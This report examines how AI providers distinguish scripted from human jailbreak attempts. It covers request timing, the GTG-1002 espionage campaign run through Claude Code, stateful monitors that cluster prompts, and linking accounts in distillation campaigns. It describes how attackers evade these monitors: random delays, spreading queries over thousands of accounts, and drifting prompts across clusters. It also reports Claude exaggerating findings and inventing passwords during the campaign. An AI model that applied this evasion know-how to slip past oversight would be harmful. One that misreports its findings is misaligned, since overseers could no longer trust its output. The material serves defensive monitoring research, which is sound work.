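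The paper's main example of automation comes from the same challenge. The user failed 613 times before succeeding with a prompt that misspelt the name of the protected table. Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would have given up after a few dozen failures. A program may well have tried the misspelling systematically, but tired people also make that kind of mistake.

### Why the automated attempts succeeded more often

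Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with at least some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked entirely by hand. The rate was 76.9% for the 160 user-challenge pairs with only automated sessions and 63.1% for the 187 with both automated and manual sessions.

These results don't establish that a program attacks better than the person it replaces. Mulla and colleagues warn that people who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes have little reason to write a script, and that a script that succeeds within seconds may look manual. Users have more reason to automate harder challenges, so the manual and automated attempts didn't cover the same mix of tasks. For some challenges, the study has only one or two automated solutions.

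Persistence also complicates the comparison. The labels depend heavily on volume, so they probably separate persistent users from casual ones as well as programs from people. Someone who loses interest after typing two prompts counts as a manual failure, while someone who makes hundreds of attempts, with or without a program, has many more chances to succeed.

The 187 mixed pairs, in which one user working on one task left traces of both manual and automated prompting, may be the most useful finding for a provider. They make up more than half of the pairs with any automation.

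### Measuring regularity

A simple measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose the gaps between prompts in one session are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 seconds. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.03. In another session, the gaps are 8, 45, 20, 130 and 12 seconds. The mean is 43 and the standard deviation is about 45, so the coefficient is about 1.05. Dividing by the mean removes the effect of speed, so a script that sent prompts at regular one-hour intervals would also score close to zero.

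The first session also shows how regular timing can reveal a script that a speed limit misses. A script that sends one prompt every two seconds sends 30 a minute, which stays within the Crucible rule of 40. It would take more than half an hour to reach 1,000 requests, but its even spacing is visible within the first minute.

Mulla and colleagues plotted individual sessions and found the same contrast. Requests are evenly spaced in their automated example, while in the manual one they come in bursts, separated by pauses in which the user was presumably studying the reply. But they published neither a formula for their regularity score nor typical values, so providers can't take a tested threshold from the study.

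A very low coefficient is good evidence that a program is sending the prompts, because people can't space their prompts to within a tenth of a second while reading and typing. A high coefficient is only weak evidence of a person, because many scripts wait for each reply before sending the next prompt, and replies differ in length. If five replies take 3, 11, 6, 4 and 16 seconds and the script responds at once, the gaps have a coefficient of about 0.6. The provider can correct for this by measuring each gap from the end of the previous reply, which leaves only the script's own delay, always a fraction of a second. The correction helps less with an attacker model, because it takes longer to write a long prompt than a short one.

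The measure can fail completely when a session mixes scripted and human prompts. If a script accounts for 95 gaps of two seconds and a person for five gaps of a minute, the coefficient for the whole session is about 2.6. That looks less regular than the human example above, even though a script sent nearly all the prompts. As with perplexity, the remedy is to score short stretches separately.

Software that passes on other people's messages can be mistaken for a human sender because its requests are as irregular as the messages it receives. When many customers write to a shop's help desk independently, the standard deviation of the gaps between their messages roughly equals the mean, so the coefficient of variation is close to 1, even though a program sends every request. An attacker can also make a script's timing irregular by adding random delays, though this slows the attack.

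Short attacks provide little timing data. PAIR's conversations with a target are at most three prompts long, so each has at most two gaps between prompts. A provider would have to pool many conversations from the same account before regular timing was strong evidence of a script.

### Reading time, parallel conversations and time of day

The delay between a reply and the next prompt is more informative when the provider compares it with the time a person would need to read the reply and type the prompt. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read. An average typist needs about another minute to type a 40-word prompt. If a prompt of that length arrives five seconds after the reply ends and responds to something in its last sentence, a program almost certainly wrote and sent it.

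Most fast prompts are weaker evidence than that, because people skim and start reading while the text is still appearing. A person can recognise a one-line refusal instantly and paste in the next template from a list. Reading time is therefore most useful when a prompt clearly depends on the details of a long reply. Operators of decoy systems can deliberately test how quickly a sender answers, but a provider watching ordinary traffic can only observe the delays that occur.

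Running many conversations in parallel is stronger evidence of a script. PAIR's standard setting runs 30 at once. If each sends one prompt a minute, no single conversation looks unusually fast, but the account as a whole sends a prompt every two seconds. A provider can count how many replies an account receives at the same moment and measure how quickly it answers each one. One person may have conversations open in three browser tabs, but can't read and answer 30 in the same minute. Several people sharing an office account can, so the count is most useful when an account belongs to one individual.

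Over longer periods, the time of day helps distinguish a script from a person, who has to sleep. A long search has to continue through the night or take many days. At one query per second, the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues used against Anthropic's classifiers would take more than seven days without a break. Anthropic's invited testers, mentioned earlier, averaged about 80 interactions per hour, or one every 45 seconds, and nobody maintains that pace for a week. But an account with customers in several countries is also busy around the clock. And a program that people start in the morning and stop in the evening runs only during office hours, as an espionage group's did in 2025.

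### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

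To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and their software split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, according to the announcement Anthropic published with the report, Claude made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

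The first version of the announcement said thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected it the next day, but Lee's article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, still gave the wrong figure after a congressional hearing in December. The difference matters for detection because 10,000 requests take about 83 minutes at two per second, but five seconds at 2,000 per second.

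The corrected rate describes the agents' intrusion work, which took place after the group had used deception to get past Claude's safeguards, so it doesn't show how fast anyone searches for a jailbreak. In this case people devised the jailbreak, and neither document gives the number of prompts they needed.

Anthropic could see only how Claude was used, so its count of requests must come from Claude's logs. It is less clear what Anthropic counted as a request. The full report also refers to "multiple operations per second", and an operation might be a prompt from the group's software or an action that Claude took through a tool.

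The rate may also combine many accounts. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told two House subcommittees that the group had built a network of many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude on parts of the attacks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic hasn't published the number of accounts. If there were 30, three requests per second would average one every ten seconds from each account. A person could hardly keep that up, but it is ordinary for a coding agent and well below the Crucible limit of 40 a minute.

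Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, and attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". Graham said that Anthropic uses classifiers for hacking activity and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or code, and that one of its systems prompted a human investigation. The speed of the requests doesn't seem to have led to the detection, but the investigators then used it to work out what kind of operation they had found, and concluded that a person couldn't have been directing each step.

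They drew the same conclusion from the balance between input and output. The group fed Claude large amounts of data and got comparatively little text back. Someone who wants an explanation usually asks for text to read, so the imbalance suggested that Claude was processing stolen files itself. Comparing input and output volume can therefore help, but a company that uses a model to sort invoices or summarise contracts would produce a similar imbalance.

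The campaign's daily schedule looked human. According to Graham, the operators followed the Chinese working day, with lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Yet Klein also told VentureBeat that the traffic was "like watching a machine pretending to be human". Both descriptions can be true because a program produced the rapid requests and people decided when it ran.

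The pauses for human review also have a recognisable length. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator's review took five to twenty minutes. A detector that starts a new session after five minutes of silence, as the Crucible study did, would often split one operation into several sessions at the points where a person took part.

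### Doubts about the autonomy

Several outside experts questioned how independent the AI had been. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), security researcher Dan Tentler asked why the attackers got what they wanted from the model 90% of the time when other users meet refusals, flattery and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, saw nothing new in the methods. The article also raised the possibility that a more traditional operation with more human involvement might have achieved more, given the low number of successful break-ins.

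Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene or which tasks the AI had sped up, CyberScoop reported. Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Klein replied that the company shares them privately with firms and research groups that have agreements with it.

Anthropic doesn't describe the operation as fully automatic. Klein said that people built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part, and that an operator had to review Claude's results before the next stage. The reviews were necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords. Anthropic estimates that without Claude, the campaign would have required a team of about ten people.

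The doubts don't give much reason to reject the request rate, which is a count from the company's own logs, but they do limit what we can conclude from it. Anthropic says it based the figure of 80% to 90% on the speed, volume and pattern of activity. Such measures give more weight to the machine's work than to the operator's. If an operator spends ten minutes choosing a target and Claude then makes 2,000 requests, the operator accounts for a tiny share of the activity but may have made the most important decision. Request counts can establish that a program did most of the sending, but they are a poor measure of how much of the planning it did.

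### When ordinary users run agents

Anthropic calls the campaign's request rates "physically impossible", meaning impossible for a person working by hand. In 2023, such traffic from a personal account would have looked very odd. Now a programmer can ask Claude Code to fix a bug and step away while it reads files, runs tests and calls the model again after each result. Several agents may work on the same task in parallel. The programmer's account then shows short gaps between requests, overlapping conversations and a large volume of input, even though there is no attack.

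For accounts that use agents, it may help to measure only the user's instructions. An agent's log normally distinguishes these from tool results, which return automatically. If an instruction arrives every ten minutes and each one sets off 50 model calls, the traffic as a whole looks mechanical, but the timing of the instructions may still look human. Measuring the instructions separately would help identify a person who probes a model by hand through an agent. This method would be less reliable where customers connect their own software, because that software can present any text as a user's instruction. It also fails when one agent instructs another.

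Attackers now use agents just as routinely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can download software that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 did. Some operations still combine automated and manual work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who broke into some systems by hand and also used an AI agent that found vulnerable systems and launched attacks by itself. The manual work produced the confirmed damage, so a provider that investigated only machine-speed activity could have missed the most harmful part.

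An attacker can also get around limits on each account's volume by using many accounts or somebody else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a case of mass copying of a model's answers in which one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The 2026 report on misuse describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests arrived under the name of a legitimate customer, for whom automated traffic may have been normal. A sudden change from the customer's usual volume or working hours might have exposed the theft, but launching a new product would cause the same change.

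## Does the sequence of prompts show that a search is under way?

In most automated attacks, each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. This leaves a pattern in the log even if the attacker slows the script until its timing looks ordinary.

Davies and colleagues ran a search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against commercial classifiers. The text it produced is hard to recognise in a single conversation, but the search itself drew a "relatively large number of flags". The UK AI Security Institute, whose red team developed the attack, says in its summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that so many flags would probably have led to bans, but the test accounts were exempt.

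The summary doesn't give the number of flags, but the method must produce many. Each query shows only whether the classifier flagged it. If the classifier flags every variant, or none, the results don't show which variant is better, so the program has to work close to the classifier's limit, where some variants pass and others don't. Even if only one in ten of the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers had been flagged, there would have been 66,000 flags.

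### What a search leaves behind

Besides refusals and flags, a program that changes a few characters or words at a time leaves long runs of near-copies. If it keeps the changes that help and drops the rest, the copies form a family tree. The 40th prompt may be much closer to the 31st, which got further than the others, than to the 39th, which failed. In attacks that put a harmful request inside a template or a story, the request stays the same while the text around it changes.

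People also keep what works, as Nasr and colleagues saw in their contest. But someone who reads a refusal can guess the reason and try an unrelated idea, such as telling a story instead of claiming to be a researcher. A human search should therefore contain fewer attempts and bigger jumps between them. This is a guess, because none of the monitoring studies described below compares human logs with automated ones. Attacker models can also switch ideas, which makes the difference smaller.

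Each trace can also come from something other than an automated attack.

| Trace | Automated attacks that leave it | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many near-copies | Best-of-N, fuzzing | A company's software sends one template with different details |
| Small edits, kept when they help | Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A person polishes a prompt that almost works |
| Many refusals before a success | Most live searches | A nurse or a novelist rewords a question that the model wrongly refused |
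| One request in changing wrappers | PAIR, fuzzing | A person tries a list of published jailbreaks |

### Stateless and stateful monitors

A monitor can notice these traces only if it keeps some record of earlier prompts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the prompts in order of arrival, and let 1 mean "reject" and 0 mean "allow". A stateless monitor C decides from the current prompt alone:

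C(xₜ) ∈ {0, 1}

A stateful monitor Cₛ decides from the current prompt and a stored state S, which it then updates by some rule U:

Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁) ∈ {0, 1}

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

If someone sends a thousand variants of a prompt, a stateless monitor makes a thousand separate decisions, and the attacker needs only one of them to be wrong. A stateful monitor starts with no history, so it might allow the first four variants, but it can reject everything similar from the fifth onwards.

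The definition doesn't specify what the state contains. It could be a count of flags against one account, a customer's last 20 prompts or a summary of everybody's traffic. Most of the differences between the monitors described below come from that choice.

### Origins in image classification

Stateful detection began with image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people hardly notice. An attacker without access to the classifier's weights finds such an alteration by sending thousands of slightly different versions and checking the label each one gets.

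*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this stream of versions instead of trying to recognise the finished picture. Its monitor uses a neural network to convert each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. It stores the lists for each user's recent pictures and measures the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones in that user's history. If the average is below a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The provider then bans the account, and the monitor clears the user's history.

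Chen and colleagues ran two existing attacks, unmodified, against this monitor. Both always succeeded. One took an average of 14,720 queries and raised 288 alarms, and the other took 325,200 queries and raised 6,377. Both raised one alarm for every 51 queries. Since the monitor can't raise an alarm until it has 50 pictures to compare, it detected the attacks about as early as its design allows. An attacker who lost an account at each alarm would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture.

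A monitor that keeps a separate history for each user is less useful against someone who moves between accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each picture with earlier pictures from all users. It computes a fingerprint, a small set of codes derived from samples of the picture. Two pictures that differ in only a few places share most of their codes, and the time to find a match hardly depends on how many pictures are stored. Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed.

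The attacker has to keep the altered picture close to the original, so some of the queries must resemble each other, and both systems exploit this. Li and colleagues assume that innocent pictures rarely resemble each other this much. Chen and colleagues made a similar assumption when they set their threshold so that 0.1% of a varied collection of pictures would raise an alarm.

A security camera breaks the assumption because it sends nearly the same picture all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on streams in which more than a quarter of the pictures were camera stills. With standard settings, Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 42% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and most of the errors came from the stills.

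Lee and colleagues cut the rate to 6%, without missing more attacks, partly by examining the order of the queries. An image classifier calculates a confidence for each label. During an attack this confidence drifts, because each new picture builds on the results of earlier ones, while for camera stills it fluctuates without a trend. Once their system has found at least 15 similar pictures, it uses a standard statistical test to check whether the confidence values are correlated over time, and raises an alarm only if they are. Such a correlation shows that the repeated queries are probably part of a search.

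### Why text is harder

An attacker can replace every word of a jailbreak prompt and still ask for the same thing, so a monitor has to compare meanings instead of characters. Innocent people also send similar prompts constantly. A class may ask about the same homework, and thousands of strangers want help with a covering letter. Sabolić and colleagues point out that a text monitor therefore has to find groups of similar prompts and also judge whether each group is harmful.

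The usual way to compare the meanings of texts is with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Scaling two lists to length 1 each, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early stateful monitor for language models that keeps a separate record for each user. It is meant to detect people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A user can easily evade a monitor that reads only their latest prompts by sending many harmless ones, so this monitor keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history and has a language model judge them together.

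The monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random innocent one, so guessing would score 50%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% when each user's prompts were judged together. With a smaller specialised classifier it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can reason about a set of prompts. The provider must also know which prompts come from the same user.

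### A monitor that works across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026). They were responding to operations like GTG-1002, in which software divided an intrusion into small tasks that each looked legitimate. To test their monitor, they built a similar attack in which a supervising model receives a hacking exercise, disguises its parts as ordinary engineering work and gives each part to a separate GPT-5.2 agent that doesn't know the overall goal. At modest false positive rates, a standard stateless monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those that spread it across several conversations.

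The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough and otherwise starts a new one.
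4. If the request is suspicious by itself, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to allow the request.

Step 4 lets several weak signals add up. Suppose the standard monitor refuses a request only when its score reaches 0.8. Five requests in a cluster, each with a score of 0.4, would all pass. But their scores total 2.0, so the cluster would go to review if the threshold for the sum of its five highest scores were 1.5.

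Step 3 keeps the system fast enough for live traffic because a provider has far fewer clusters than past requests. But it can split a single search into several clusters when the prompts drift. For example, three prompts might have the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96), with a joining threshold of 0.6. Each prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to the one before it. The first two form a cluster, but the third has a similarity of only 0.57 to the cluster's centre, so it starts a new one. The same thing can happen with real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more. In testing, attackers split their work across neighbouring clusters just by renaming files or changing vocabulary, and Brown and colleagues responded by letting the monitor use evidence from several related clusters.

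They hid 50 of their attacks in ordinary traffic from coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The table compares the stateful monitor with a standard monitor that uses the same language model.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
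| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

At the higher background level, the stateful monitor could also catch 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of innocent conversations, whereas the standard monitor had to refuse 9%. An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused any harmful request in it, but a single refusal might not stop an attacker who has other accounts.

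The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the higher background, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. The stateful monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, and the rest had to wait for the language model's review.

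In Brown and colleagues' figures, both monitors get worse as background traffic grows. They say the stateful monitor's advantage also narrows, but the figures show this less clearly. It leads by 6 to 12 percentage points with less background traffic and by about 11 with more, but the false positive rates differ, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable. A large provider probably has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, and the experiment can't show how much of the lead would remain at that ratio.

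### Ordinary jailbreaks against stateful monitors

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Brown and colleagues had designed the monitor to catch divided tasks and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. The red-teamers kept using variants of the same attack after changing accounts, so the monitor clustered the variants together and the language model could read several at once.

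This is the closest available evidence on how persistent people fare against such a monitor, but it is weak evidence about prompts typed by hand. The red-teamers had both a browser interface and attacker models, and the published results don't separate the prompts they typed from those a program wrote.

Sabolić and colleagues ran the more direct test in November 2026, using a monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues' design. Their monitor sends a cluster for review once it contains five different prompts, however suspicious they are. A language model reads up to eight of the cluster's prompts, starting with any that the ordinary classifier blocked. If the model judges the group harmful, the system blocks every later prompt that falls into that cluster. Otherwise, the model reviews the cluster again when it has 11 members, then 23, 47 and so on, so even a very large cluster needs few reviews.

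They attacked this monitor with versions of Boundary Point Jailbreaking and PAIR, using 35 harmful requests, most chosen because they were hard to jailbreak. Neither attack tried to avoid the monitor's stateful part. The table also includes a simpler method in which an attacker model writes thousands of independent prompts without learning from the results.

| Attack | Maximum queries per request | Success against the stateless classifier | Success against the stateful monitor |
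| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Independent prompts | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

The number of requests on which Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded fell from 27 to none, and the number for PAIR fell from 28 to 3. The monitor typically blocked an attack's cluster within a few queries. After that, almost every variant got the same refusal, so the program could no longer distinguish better prompts from worse ones.

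The experiment made PAIR's prompts easier to group than they might be in practice. Each prompt contained the harmful request word for word after a changing introduction, whereas PAIR normally lets the attacker model rewrite the whole prompt. Boundary Point Jailbreaking started with a fifth of the request's characters replaced at random and restored them step by step. The attack runs also contained no innocent traffic, although such traffic had weakened the monitor in Brown and colleagues' tests. These results are only for unmodified attacks, and versions that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to the monitor succeeded in up to 100% of cases.

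In a separate test, the monitor blocked 3.5% of innocent prompts, ten times as many as the stateless classifier blocked on its own. Sabolić and colleagues had removed borderline prompts, such as role-play templates, from the innocent set, so they expect a higher rate in real use. Once the system has blocked a cluster, it also blocks anyone else whose prompt falls in that cluster.

### Automation or repetition?

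The table's last row suggests that these monitors detect repetition. A program that sends independent prompts doesn't use its failures to guide a search, yet the monitor stopped it almost as well as it stopped PAIR. Both monitors group prompts with similar meanings and check whether the group looks harmful. They don't measure how fast the prompts arrive or estimate who wrote them, so they would treat a group of prompts typed by a person the same way.

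A persistent person could easily set off the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested. At about 80 interactions an hour, the pace of Anthropic's invited testers, a person can send five rewordings of one request in less than four minutes. The monitor receives no account information, so it treats five attempts by one person the same as one attempt from each of five accounts. Someone who jumps between ideas is more likely to avoid it because the prompts may land in different clusters, especially if the request is only a small part of a long fictional scene.

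Brown and colleagues' monitor responds more to requests repeated across sessions than to repetition within one. In the red-teaming exercise, it flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. This is partly because the monitor's language model is instructed to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than a pattern across several. The monitor may therefore be less likely to flag a person who argues with a chatbot for an hour in one session than someone who makes the same attempts in 20 new ones.

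Treating separate sessions as stronger evidence can also cause errors, because strangers who paste the same popular jailbreak would form a dense cluster across many accounts, much like a coordinated campaign.

The monitors can also miss automated attacks that don't repeat similar prompts. The reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested needed only one ten-turn conversation for each attack. An agent that tries a request once and moves on to a different topic leaves no group of variants for the monitors to find, and a suffix computed on an open model may arrive in a single prompt.

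The size of a cluster is better evidence of a program than the monitor's flag. Either a person or a program could write five variants of one request, but a person is very unlikely to write 5,000 in a day. To use size as evidence, a provider has to establish that the variants come from one source.

The order of the prompts might also help, but both text monitors discard most of it. Brown and colleagues' system sorts the evidence by suspicion before the language model reads it, and Sabolić and colleagues' system puts blocked prompts first. A provider could adapt the test that Lee and colleagues use for images by recording the classifier's suspicion score for each variant and checking whether the scores drift downwards, as they should when a program keeps the edits that help. Thousands of strangers pasting the same template should produce no drift. A person patiently improving a prompt by hand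 would also produce a downward drift, but probably over dozens of attempts instead of thousands.

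## How are accounts tied together when an attack is spread over many of them?

Five thousand variants of one request point to a program only if they come from a single source, and an attacker with many accounts can make them look like they came from unrelated people. The search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. Spread over 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic counted across three copying campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, the same search would need about 27 queries per account. If the classifiers flagged one query in ten, each account would collect two or three flags, about as many as a curious person could trigger in an evening.

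Twenty-seven queries are too few to break either of the volume limits that Mulla and colleagues applied to Crucible, and there are few gaps between them for judging timing. The provider's log still contains the night-time traffic and the parallel conversations, but they are spread over different accounts. To see these patterns, the provider needs account linkage, which means showing that several accounts belong to one actor.

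### What links accounts

Some links arise when somebody opens and pays for the accounts, and others arise from the requests.

| What the accounts share | How one actor could cause it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details | One card pays for many accounts | An employer pays for its staff |
| IP addresses | One program uses a few machines | An office, a university or a privacy service |
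| Request metadata, such as details of the connecting software | The same software runs every account | Many people use that software |
| Timing | A controller starts and stops the accounts together | Office hours, or the launch of a new model |
| Prompt structure | One template or generator produces the prompts | Customers use the same app or copy a published template |
| Suspicion at another company | The actor uses several providers | The other company made a mistake |

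Any one of these links can be a coincidence, and coincidences are common among the accounts of a large provider. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some detail, roughly 500,000 unrelated pairs will match. Requiring a second match with the same odds brings the expected number below one, but only if the two details are independent. Often they aren't, since colleagues in one office share an address, a payment card and working hours.

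Mistakes also spread when a provider chains links. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, treating all three as one actor relies on both links being right.

### Three campaigns against Claude

The most detailed public reports on linking accounts concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but in a distillation campaign a competitor collects the answers by mass querying. In its February disclosure, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running such campaigns against Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic reports over 16 million exchanges in total, or roughly 700 per account.

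DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest at over 150,000 exchanges, is the clearest example of accounts that a provider could link. The accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted the synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which software distributes requests over many accounts to get more of them through and attract less attention. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

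Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges. If there were fewer than a thousand accounts, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, so individual accounts were busy. The accounts were of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which Anthropic says made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

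MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest, at over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed it to MiniMax using request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. The campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary developers also switch on release day, so a switch by one account is little evidence that it belongs to a campaign, but it is better evidence when accounts already under suspicion switch together.

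Most of the evidence Anthropic describes is about identifying the company behind the accounts, which is a different task from linking the accounts to each other. In explaining how it first noticed the campaigns, Anthropic mainly says that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but the pattern stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic doesn't say what the metadata contained, so outsiders can't judge how easily someone could forge it.

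### How far to trust the accusations

All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In the same post, Anthropic argues for US export controls on advanced chips, which would hold those competitors back, and the post includes no logs that others could check. Neither the post nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026), which covers a later accusation by the US government, includes a reply from any of the accused companies.

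Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, with Google citing one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Google Cloud's threat intelligence report covers such attacks and describes disabling accounts and projects associated with malicious users.

In September, a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three developers of distillation, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. This is probably only partly independent confirmation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the advisory repeats the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and points to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It says DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet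 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI had released them.

According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, the signs of a campaign include similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. StepFun allegedly ran pools of employee accounts and balanced sessions among them. The advisory also describes systems that automatically strip identifying metadata from requests. Request metadata helped Anthropic identify all three companies in February, but it may already be becoming less useful because of such systems.

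Anthropic made its largest accusation in a June letter to US lawmakers. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a keen user might send, but the average can hide busy days. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report on misuse puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges that day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, and limits on individual accounts might have caught them.

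The September total was also more than five times the June figure. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives 151 million queries for Alibaba. The copying may have continued after the letter, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it. Such a count depends on which activity the provider treats as part of the campaign.

### Many people behind one account

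The boundary of an attack is hardest to draw when someone resells access. The reseller mentioned earlier, which had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, spread its traffic over Anthropic's service and outside cloud platforms, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. Anthropic thinks the reseller mixed in unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

The mixture may have a simpler explanation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells American AI services to people in China. Its customers include students, professors, developers and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. They connect through "transfer stations", which pass on each request and hide its origin. Resellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk, dividing one subscription among several customers, and selling logs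 of customers' conversations to companies that train models. On this account, the resellers' main business is serving ordinary customers, and the logs are "just a happy by-product".

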